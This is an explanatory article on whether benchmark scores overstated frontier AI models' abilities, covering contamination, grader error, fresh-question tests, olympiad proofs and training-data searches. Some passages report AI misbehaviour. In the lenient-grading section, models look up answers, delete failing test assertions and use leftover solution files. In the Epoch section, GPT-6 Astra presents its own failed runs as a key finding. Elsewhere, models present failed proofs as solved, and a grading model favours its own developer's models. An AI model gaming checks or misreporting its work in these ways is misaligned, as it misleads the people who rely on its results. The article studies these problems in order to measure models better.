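# Whether benchmark scores overstated what frontier AI models could do, 2024–2026

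## What it means for a benchmark score to overstate competence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from vast quantities of text to produce text and computer code. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark down into a task and a metric that together stand for some ability. One of its examples is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric counts an answer as right if it exactly matches the stored answer.

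A grader determines whether an answer counts as correct. For GSM8K, it can be a few lines of code. Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench run tests on the software the model has changed. For an essay or a business report, the grader may be a human expert or another language model with a list of criteria (a rubric). *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the trade-offs. Code is cheap and consistent but tends to reject valid answers in an unexpected form. A model can grade free-form work, but someone has to check its grades against human ones, and human experts are slow and expensive. The score is usually the share of tasks that the grader passes. When a model works through many steps with tools, the score measures the model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

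By late 2026 scores on several hard benchmarks were close to the maximum, but employers had automated few jobs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the announcement of a new flagship model, reported 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. Scores on some tests were lower. OpenAI reported 72.6% for the same model on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the operation of a computer.

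*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of an experiment at the research group Epoch AI, calls this mismatch a "productivity paradox" and traces it to how people build and use benchmarks. Designers often set a test's difficulty to separate new models from older ones, without comparing them to human work. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train a model for the test, as schools drill pupils for the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and this is the only one of the three practices that makes the score itself wrong.

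### A wrong number and a wrong inference

People who say that benchmarks overstate what AI can do can mean two different things. Suppose a model scores 90% on a published set of algebra problems. One critic says the score is too high because the model would get only 70% on new problems of the same kind. Another accepts that the model would also solve 90% of new problems, but objects when a manager concludes that it can take over an engineer's calculations. Testing the model on new algebra problems would settle the first objection, but a score of 90% on them would not show that the model can do the engineer's calculations.

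The manager's case is about what psychologists call construct validity, which is how far a test score is evidence for the ability people infer from it. Psychologists long ago had to ask, for example, whether a questionnaire really measures a personality trait. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence of ability on problems with awkward numbers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, defines a related idea, external validity, as whether results under test conditions carry over to real-world conditions.

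Weak construct validity is common. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and about 41% used at least some tasks constructed for the purpose, such as questions about the beliefs of characters in fictional conversations. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. The review stops at 2024, so it leaves out the more realistic tests of paid work that came later, but it covers the research tradition those tests grew out of. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, and that a mathematics benchmark matters to them only as a means of finding out.

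### Four quantities and three gaps

The two complaints are easier to keep apart with four quantities.

- S is the reported score, the figure that a developer or tester publishes.
- V is the valid score, which the model would get on unseen tasks of the same kind with an error-free grader.
- A is the acceptance rate, the share of real tasks on which the person who needs the work would accept the model's result.
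- R is the share of work automated, meaning the share of real tasks that models in fact do.

The distance between a high score and low automation then splits into three parts:

S − R = (S − V) + (V − A) + (A − R)

The equation holds for any four numbers because V and A cancel. It is useful because each bracket has its own causes and remedy. S − V is score inflation, which better tests would remove. V − A is the proxy gap, which arises because the model can do the test tasks but those tasks represent the work poorly. A − R is the deployment gap, the work that a model could do acceptably but that nobody has given it, perhaps because of cost, law, habit or distrust.

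The split matters because a correct criticism of a benchmark may explain only a small part of the total distance. Suppose S is 0.90, V is 0.80, A is 0.35 and R is 0.05. The total distance is then 0.85, of which inflation makes up 0.10, the proxy gap 0.45 and the deployment gap 0.30. A critic who proved that the benchmark had leaked into the training data would have explained less than an eighth of that distance.

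Epoch's experiment is a concrete example of the proxy gap. Hong and colleagues gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, but every output would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under study. The models therefore scored 65% on tasks where their acceptance rate was about zero, and both figures were correct. Hong (2026) later tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and they did not meet the employee standard either.

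That zero understates A for the job as a whole, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the set after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The chart task is also a small example of the deployment gap, since Epoch reports that it has only partly automated this step.

Reliability can create a proxy gap even when the test and the work consist of the same tasks. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent (a model that acts over many steps) with a 75% chance of success on each attempt. The chance that all three of three attempts succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. A benchmark table might report any of these three figures as the score. The 98% may be what matters to a programmer who can discard bad drafts, but an airline that lets the agent change customers' bookings has to care about the 42%.

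Nobody measures S, V, A and R on the same tasks. A published S may come from competition mathematics, an estimate of A from freelance projects, and an estimate of R from a survey that counts firms or working hours. Subtracting a survey percentage from a mathematics score gives a meaningless number. The sum is a guide to reasoning about where a shortfall comes from, and published figures will not add up. A bracket can also be negative. R can exceed A, for instance, where a company uses a model for work that its customers find unacceptable.

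Another difficulty is that no one observes V directly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. V is roughly generalized accuracy with the grader's mistakes removed. According to NIST's analysis, two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not across the wider population. A gap of a few points between S and V can therefore come from which questions happened to be chosen, without any leak or trick.

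### Four suspected sources of inflation

Luck is as likely to lower a score as to raise it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) therefore describes a score as the sum of true quality, systematic bias and random noise. Critics of benchmarks usually have four sources of bias in mind.

Contamination means that a model's training data contain test questions or their solutions. The model can then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. In soft contamination, the training data contain items with the same content in different words, which a search for copied text will miss.

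Faulty tests have wrong answer keys, unclear instructions or checks that do not fit the task. They are not rare. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch's reviewers verified one benchmark, graded three as flawed and lacked the information to judge four more.

Benchmark-targeted training is training or tuning that a developer does to raise a particular score, whether or not it uses the test items. It does not always count as inflation. If practice on competition problems also makes a model better at new competition problems, V rises along with S, and any harm shows up in the proxy gap.

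Lenient grading means that the grader accepts wrong or incomplete work. This can happen because there are too few checks or because the model finds a way around them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists examples of models looking up benchmark answers online, removing test assertions they were failing, and finding solution files left in the test environment.

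Averaging benchmark scores cancels noise, the errors that point in different directions, but not a bias that the benchmarks share. This limits an argument from Kearns, who suggests that many imperfect benchmarks of mathematics could together give a good estimate of mathematical ability, by the law of large numbers. If developers train on public problem collections in general, every public mathematics benchmark may overstate ability, in which case the average will too.

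### Grader errors cut both ways

It is tempting to assume that a bad grader always makes models look better. A little algebra shows otherwise. Suppose that a model truly succeeds on a share p of the tasks in a test. The grader accepts a share a of the failures (the false-positive rate) and rejects a share b of the successes (the false-negative rate). Correct answers that get through contribute p(1 − b) to the score, and wrong answers that get through contribute (1 − p)a, so that

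reported rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Subtracting p leaves an error of a − p(a + b). This is positive for small p and negative for large p, and it changes sign at p = a/(a + b). Take a grader that passes one wrong answer in five and fails one right answer in ten, so that a = 0.2 and b = 0.1:

| True success rate p | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reported rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
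| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 | +0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.07 |

The same faulty test overstates a weak model's competence and understates a strong one's. A weak model produces many wrong answers, some of which the grader may mark correct. A strong model produces mostly right answers, so nearly all of the grader's mistakes are right answers marked wrong. The test also narrows the measured gap between models. If their true scores are 0.5 and 0.9, the gap appears as 28 points instead of 40, so progress from one model to the next looks slower than it was.

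*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern for language models that act as graders. In its example, the grader passes 30% of wrong answers (a = 0.3) and fails 10% of correct ones (b = 0.1), so reported scores overstate true success rates below 75% and understate those above it. The paper estimates the true success rate, p, from the reported one with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests: p = (reported rate − a)/(1 − a − b). With these error rates, a reported 30% corresponds to a true success rate of zero, because the grader would pass 30% of the answers even if all of them were wrong. People must mark a sample of answers by hand to estimate a and b. At that reported 30%, the paper estimates that a confidence interval narrower than ten points requires roughly 200 hand-marked answers.

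The simple formula assumes that a and b depend only on the grader, which is doubtful. A stronger model's wrong answers may be more plausible, so the grader may accept more of them. A developer who trains a model against a particular grader may also reward errors that the grader doesn't detect. In either case a is higher for that model, and the reassuring negative error in the last row of the table can shrink or vanish.

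The formula also limits the maximum score. With b at 0.1, a perfect model scores 90%. If a model scored 98% on such a test, the most likely explanation would be that it was reproducing the faulty key's wrong answers, and contamination is an obvious way it could have learned them. Contamination is a separate problem from grader error because it raises p itself on the published tasks, above what the model would achieve on new ones.

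Scores can also be too low because testers did not get the best out of the model. Elicitation is the work testers put into prompts, scaffold and budget to bring out what a model can do. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found that the grader required "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. With these faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Anthropic does not separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the fixes, but together they raised the score by 53 percentage points.

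Elicitation can also inflate a score. Testers who adjust their prompts on the questions used for the final score fit the prompts to those questions, and the International Network's guidance is to keep a separate set of questions for the final run. A developer has much more reason to look for faults in a test if its model's first score is 42% than if it is 95%.

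## Mathematics and forecasting questions that no model could have seen

Fresh questions are the cleanest check on contamination because a model cannot have memorised the answer to a question written after its training ended. If a model scores 90% on a published test and 80% on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, the published score was about ten points too high. Many disputes about such checks are over whether the new questions were as hard as the old ones.

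### A second copy of a school mathematics test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K designed to match its difficulty. GSM8K's word problems had been public since 2021. The team, at the data company Scale AI, paid people to write the new problems. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps to solve. Other annotators then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. It also dropped problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because language models are less accurate with large numbers. The final set contains 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts.

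People could hardly tell the two sets apart. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 new ones, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. A model's lower score on GSM1k is therefore hard to attribute to harder problems.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Fall (points) |
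|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

Scores fell most for small models with freely downloadable weights. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets or slightly better on the new one.

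Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that leaked material gives a model the answers to a share c of the test, spread evenly over easy and hard questions, and that the model would solve a share V without help. The leak only matters for questions it would otherwise get wrong, so

S = V + c(1 − V), and the inflation is c(1 − V).

For Yi-6B-Chat, with V at 0.357, an eight-point fall corresponds to c of about 12%. The same leak would have added less than one point to GPT-4o's score, because GPT-4o could already solve 93% of the problems. The comparison has a random error of about one point, so GSM1k cannot show whether GPT-4o had seen leaked questions, only that any leak made little difference to its score.

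Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the leading models' results. The models may have reasoned well enough to solve new problems anyway, or their developers may have cleaned the training data more carefully. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of inflation. Its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone, so the team thought the first explanation more likely.

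Copied questions were probably not the whole cause of the falls in score either. Models tend to give a high probability to text they saw in training. The team found that models that gave GSM8K's questions a higher probability also tended to fall further, but the correlation was modest (0.36). Math-Shepherd's score fell by seven points although it gave the questions a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on material that resembled the test, which would be soft contamination, or picked the version that scored best on the test.

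The size of the drops also depended on the prompt. When the team replaced the worked examples in the prompt and changed the answer format, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while the drop for an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5. The broad pattern across model families remained, but a difference of two or three points for a single model means little.

Altering old problems is easier than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Most models' scores fell, though GPT-4o's hardly moved. It also added irrelevant remarks to problems, such as that five of the kiwis in a pile were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five, and scores fell by up to 65 points. Critics replied that the templates often produced larger numbers, which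 make the arithmetic harder, and that many of the smaller falls were no larger than the random variation expected with 100 problems. Adding irrelevant remarks creates a different and trickier test, so a fall in scores there is evidence of fragile reasoning but little evidence about whether the original score was inflated.

A rewording check on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, provides even weaker evidence. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions to describe key terms indirectly, and six models' scores fell by an average of seven points. With only 100 questions, a single model's score can easily be off by that much. GPT-4o may also have made some questions harder or changed their meaning. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 29% on the original wording, close to the 25%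 expected from guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in how the test was run.

### Contests that supply new problems every year

By 2025 school word problems were too easy to separate leading models. A second reason to prefer harder tests is that a model that fails half the questions has much more to gain from having seen the answers. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) uses hard problems from mathematics competitions, whose organisers write new ones each year and check that nobody has used them before. It tests models within hours or days of the contest, before a developer could plausibly have trained on the problems, and flags any model released after the contest.

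The project also used the contests to re-examine the 2024 edition of AIME, an American exam with whole-number answers, which had become a standard benchmark. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 papers and used human results to correct for difficulty, assuming that if a given percentile of contestants did equally well in both years, a model should too. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 paper than this predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The difference was much smaller for HMMT, a less famous university-run contest.

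These are large errors, and they may be underestimates. The team searched the web and found problems similar to eight of the 30 in the 2025 AIME, so the exam was not entirely new. Those eight were mostly easy problems, which models would probably have solved anyway.

However, contamination did not account for most of the models' ability. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% over four answer-only contests from 2025. It scored 95.0% on AIME and 88.3% on HMMT, where the top 1% of human entrants scored 84.4% and 66.8%. GPT-5 came out months after the contests, so contamination can't be ruled out for its own scores. But Balunovic and colleagues found in February 2025 that earlier models' strong results on old contests largely carried over to new ones.

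### Right answers and bad proofs

A contest that checks only final answers gives full marks for a lucky guess or a pattern that happens to hold, but the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) requires complete proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested models on the six USAMO problems within hours of the problems' release in March 2025, and later added newer models. Each model tried every problem four times. Two experts with olympiad backgrounds marked each proof out of seven, for a maximum total of 42 points.

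Seven of the 11 models averaged two points or less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model available before the contest to do much better, averaged 10.3. The best model to become available later, an updated DeepSeek-R1, reached 12.6, or 30%.

Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their work as a solution. They skipped crucial steps by calling them "trivial", or checked a pattern on small cases and declared it true in general. Some habits apparently came from training that rewards a clearly marked final answer. When asked to find every number with a certain property, the model QwQ worked out that all even numbers qualify, but gave only 2 as its final answer.

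USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems and are also marked more strictly. Epoch AI placed AIME, USAMO and International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems on a single difficulty scale. The public models of 2025 solved more than 95% of problems rated up to 5, while GPT-5 solved more than 67% of those rated 6 or 7. Some of the collapse on the USAMO would therefore have happened under any marking scheme, and the collapse can be explained without contamination. The AIME score could accurately measure how well a model finds answers and still mislead anyone who took it as a measure of how well the model proves theorems, which makes this a proxy gap.

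Petrov and colleagues also tried using models instead of experts to mark the answers, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. The marks were inflated most for the weakest work, as the algebra in section 1 predicts for a lenient grader. Human experts gave QwQ 1.2 points out of 42, but o3-mini gave it 23.8, the highest mark o3-mini gave any model. The updated DeepSeek-R1's score rose less, from 12.6 to 18.4. o4-mini's marks were closer to the experts', but it favoured answers from models made by OpenAI, its own developer.

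Models then improved at proofs very quickly. The marks below are all out of 42.

| Contest | System | Mark | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | Experts recruited by researchers |
| IMO, July 2025 | GPT-5, best of 32 proofs | 16 | Experts recruited by researchers |
| IMO, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, unreleased system | 35 | IMO graders |
| USAMO, March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 40 | A jury of three AI models |
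| IMO, July 2026 | RedNote, dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers |

Scores on the 2025 IMO depended heavily on the system tested. Balunovic and colleagues had GPT-5 write 32 proofs per problem and pick the best by judging a knockout tournament between them. GPT-5 still fell short of the 19 points needed for bronze. One of their judges looked through some of the unselected proofs from the models tested and estimated that scores would have dropped below 10% without this selection. An unreleased Google model earned gold on the same problems, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed its mark in a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Google had given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips on olympiad problems. OpenAI also reported 35 points for an unreleased model, graded by former medallists it had recruited.

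Public models caught up by the following spring. Enterprise DNA, a training company, reported that in MathArena's tests shortly after the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on the contest, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%. MathArena had replaced its human experts with a jury of three models, chosen to limit any one model's bias towards its own work.

Machine marking of proofs remains a weak point. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct USAMO solutions and compared 20 models' marks with those of human experts. No model agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with one another. The experts themselves gave the same mark to 58% of solutions and came within a point of each other on 85%.

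But a lenient jury alone could not have produced GPT-5.4's result. If each proof is counted as simply right or wrong, and the jury passed every right proof and half of the wrong ones, the correction from section 1 turns a reported 95% into a true rate of (0.95 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 90%.

The 2026 IMO removed most of the remaining doubt. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, was the first AI to get a perfect score. The technology company Huawei also announced a perfect score. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished and had to submit their answers within a time limit. RedNote said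 its rules barred human help and that the organisers marked its proofs. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. An investor who ran the problems through four other leading systems reported a perfect 42 points for each, but this trial was informal.

In 16 months, the best result on a new olympiad paper rose from about a quarter of the marks to all of them. Critics were right to say in early 2025 that scores based only on final answers overstated how well models could write proofs, but that criticism no longer applies to olympiad problems.

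### FrontierMath and the missing 15 points

Private problems are another defence against leaks, provided they stay private. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and kept off the internet. When Epoch introduced it in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%.

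Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Its later post *OpenAI and FrontierMath* said that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to them and their solutions, apart from a held-out set. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement. Balunovic and colleagues cite the arrangement as an example of the drawbacks of private benchmarks, since outsiders cannot check the results and some developers may get access that others lack.

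The suspicion grew in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and Epoch measured its score at about 10%. Epoch suggested innocent explanations for the lower score. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or allowed the model more computation, and it had tested the model on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. OpenAI's December chart had included a lower figure, close to Epoch's, for a run with less computation. An OpenAI engineer said the company had tuned the released version for everyday use and speed.

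These reasons fit the evidence better than leaked answers do. If o3 had learned FrontierMath's solutions in training, the released version would probably have known them too, and Epoch's larger set still contained many problems that OpenAI could see. Because of that overlap, Epoch's lower score does not rule out contamination either. The cleanest test would compare a model's results on the held-out problems with its results on the rest. The episode does show that buyers of the released o3 could not expect the advertised 25% in ordinary use, because that score came from a different version of the model, run in a more expensive way.

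The argument over the 25% score has since lost most of its practical importance, because OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier, which leaves almost nothing to measure. But a score that a developer reports on a benchmark it helped fund cannot by itself prove that the result is honest. Problems that had no answer to leak provide better evidence.

### Questions from new research

MathArena retired its contests in 2026 because models had become too good at them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which draws on newly published research papers. In ArXivMath, models must find a final answer that a recent paper established. In BrokenArXiv, they are asked to prove a claim that a recent paper shows to be false, to test whether they object. ArXivLean requires a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check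 every step. The first two normally get new questions every month, and old editions are dropped. Models can run calculations but have no internet access, because the answers are online.

In the conference version of *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 scored 74% on the research-level questions. The team made the benchmark harder in August 2026 by favouring problems that mathematicians had described as open. Of that month's 57 ArXivMath questions, 25 came from papers that had just resolved such a problem. By autumn, GPT-6.1 Sol led with 80.6% across the three current benchmarks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, scored 54%. GPT-5, the leading model a year earlier, scored just under 20%.

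Because new editions keep coming out, Dekoninck and colleagues can compare a model's results on questions from before and after its release, and they report that the two are almost always very consistent. This comparison repeats the GSM1k experiment every month on far harder questions, and it suggests that contamination now adds little to these scores. One reason for caution is that OpenAI's models select and draft the questions, and an OpenAI model has the top score. A human reviewer checks every question, but nobody knows whether the selection favours OpenAI's models.

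The models have also become less likely to present wrong answers as correct. In the August editions, GPT-6.1 Sol never presented a false statement as proved, and it presented all its wrong ArXivMath answers as guesses. In early 2025, almost every failed olympiad proof came with a claim of success.

Consistent scores on new questions show that a model can handle more questions of that kind, but not how far the skill extends. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) set 80 programming problems that the best models solved perfectly in Python or JavaScript, then asked for solutions in five deliberately awkward languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The best result in any of these languages was 11%, even with the documentation in the prompt and up to five attempts with error messages. New Python problems would not have revealed this drop, though its size is uncertain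 because the languages are also hard for people and the experiments gave models much less time and fewer tools than a modern coding agent has.

### Open problems and the missing denominator

The strongest evidence against memorisation is a correct answer to a question that nobody had answered, because no training set could have contained it. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture P ≠ NP. Mathematicians had been trying to settle the question since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for Lean. Lean checks proofs mechanically, so the result does not depend on a lenient grader.

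Models may still rely heavily on existing literature. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the organisers of First Proof, a test of research mathematics, found models especially good at finding obscure references and persistently applying well-known techniques. In one case, a model completed a strategy that the mathematicians who posed the problem had thought of but found too tedious. Mathematicians also work from the literature, so this doesn't diminish the result, but it suggests that models will do best on problems that known methods can solve with enough effort.

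A solved open problem does not show how often a model succeeds. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts…*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Its success rate was therefore about 9% at most, counting partial progress as success.

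Neither the 9% nor the 372 measures general mathematical ability. Nobody knows how many of the 4,000 problems are solvable with present methods, and a single prompt is a modest attempt at a question that specialists have failed to answer. ArXivMath has the opposite bias, because each of its questions comes from a paper that has just answered it, so all of them are solvable. This difference in selection could explain much of the gap between 9% and 80%, even if the models were equally strong.

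First Proof comes closer to a usable rate because its organisers fixed the list of problems in advance and published the failures. They collected ten research problems for the June 2026 round and paid experts to judge the proofs by a journal's standard of "accept with minor revisions". ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which used the same model but could consult several others when stuck, solved six or seven. Six successes in ten problems are compatible with a true rate from about 30% to just over 80%. Some wrong answers cost almost $1,000 in computation. Scientific American describes the models as useful assistants that also produced a great deal of rubbish for experts to sort through. For a mathematician deciding whether to use a model, the time spent reading bad proofs matters as much as the number of good ones.

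### Questions about the future

Forecasting contests rule out leaked answers more completely than any mathematics test, because the answers do not exist when entrants make their forecasts. Entrants give probabilities for events such as an election result or a price passing some level. The organisers score these against the actual outcomes once they are known, which leaves little room for lenient grading.

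In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, as AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Winning takes some luck as well as skill, and a developer can enter several systems, so the result is weaker evidence about typical AI forecasters than about the best ones.

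*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Metaculus contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring but had been 20 points a year before that.

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If these gaps are 100 times the difference in natural logarithms, as in its usual head-to-head scores, a lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the true outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did (e^0.2 ≈ 1.22). A lead of 0.26 points means a probability about 0.26% higher.

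The bots' progress cannot come from memorised outcomes. It may come partly from other people's published forecasts and from market prices, which human forecasters also use. The contests leave out part of a professional analyst's work, because the organisers choose the questions and word them precisely enough that everyone can agree on the answer.

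## Olmo 3: what happens when training data resembles the test

Testing a model on fresh questions shows whether it memorised answers, but largely fails to detect practice on many problems of the same type, because that practice helps with fresh questions too. Measuring the amount of practice requires searching the training data, which most developers keep secret. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 30 language models and found that developers reported the overlap between training and test data for only nine. Outsiders could search the openly licensed training data of four of these models, but had to trust the developers' own figures for the other five.

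Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the exceptions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that includes the data for every stage of training. The models first learn from about six trillion tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from the web. A shorter stage concentrates on mathematics, code and question answering, and post-training then teaches the models to follow instructions and reason. The models come in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

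### Searching for the same problem in other words

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched this data for soft contamination. They counted a training item as equivalent to a test item if learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item.

The team took all the post-training data and a random 1% of the earlier data, about 260 gigabytes of text altogether. A model turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar content close together. For each test problem, the team ranked the passages by how close their embeddings were to the problem's. Many close passages only shared a topic with the problem, so Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each was equivalent to it, checking up to 100 passages from each of five datasets. A stronger Gemini model rechecked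 the pairs that Flash had accepted.

In one matched pair, the test problem comes from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises. It gives a string of 0s and 1s and asks for the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any unbroken stretch. The training item asks for the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list of whole numbers. The two texts share few words, but counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, and the same short loop solves both. A programmer still has to notice this conversion, so calling the two problems "equivalent" is generous.

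The team checked the judge by marking 190 pairs by hand. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs that people considered the same problem and at most 5.5% of those people rejected. It did worse when the test problem was a special case of the training problem, missing 16.5% of such pairs for MBPP and 30.4% for CodeForces, a set of programming competition problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their counts are lower bounds, which is a safer conclusion for MBPP than for CodeForces. About 40% of a sample of MBPP's closest matches were judged equivalent. Even if the judge wrongly accepted 5.5% of non-equivalent matches and missed no equivalent ones, the correction from section 1 gives a true share of (0.40 − 0.055)/(1 − 0.055), or about 37%. Equivalents of CodeForces problems are much rarer, and a problem counts as contaminated if even one of its matches is accepted. If a judge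 wrongly accepted 1% of non-equivalent matches, 63% of problems with 100 matches and no real equivalent would appear contaminated (1 − 0.99^100). The recheck makes such errors less likely, but the hand-marked sample is too small to rule out a rate of 1%. Under the recheck, a training item also needed only to give significant insight into a major part of the test problem, which is a looser standard than being enough to solve it.

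### What the data contained

The search found at least one equivalent for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems had different statements but the same underlying algorithm, and only about 10% were plain paraphrases. The team found no equivalents for MuSR, a set of short murder mysteries, so soft contamination varies greatly between benchmarks.

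The search also found ordinary contamination. One post-training dataset contained verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which the Allen Institute had reported scores. The institute has since fixed the error. The copies were in the data for reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model attempts problems and receives rewards for correct answers. Olmo's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage.

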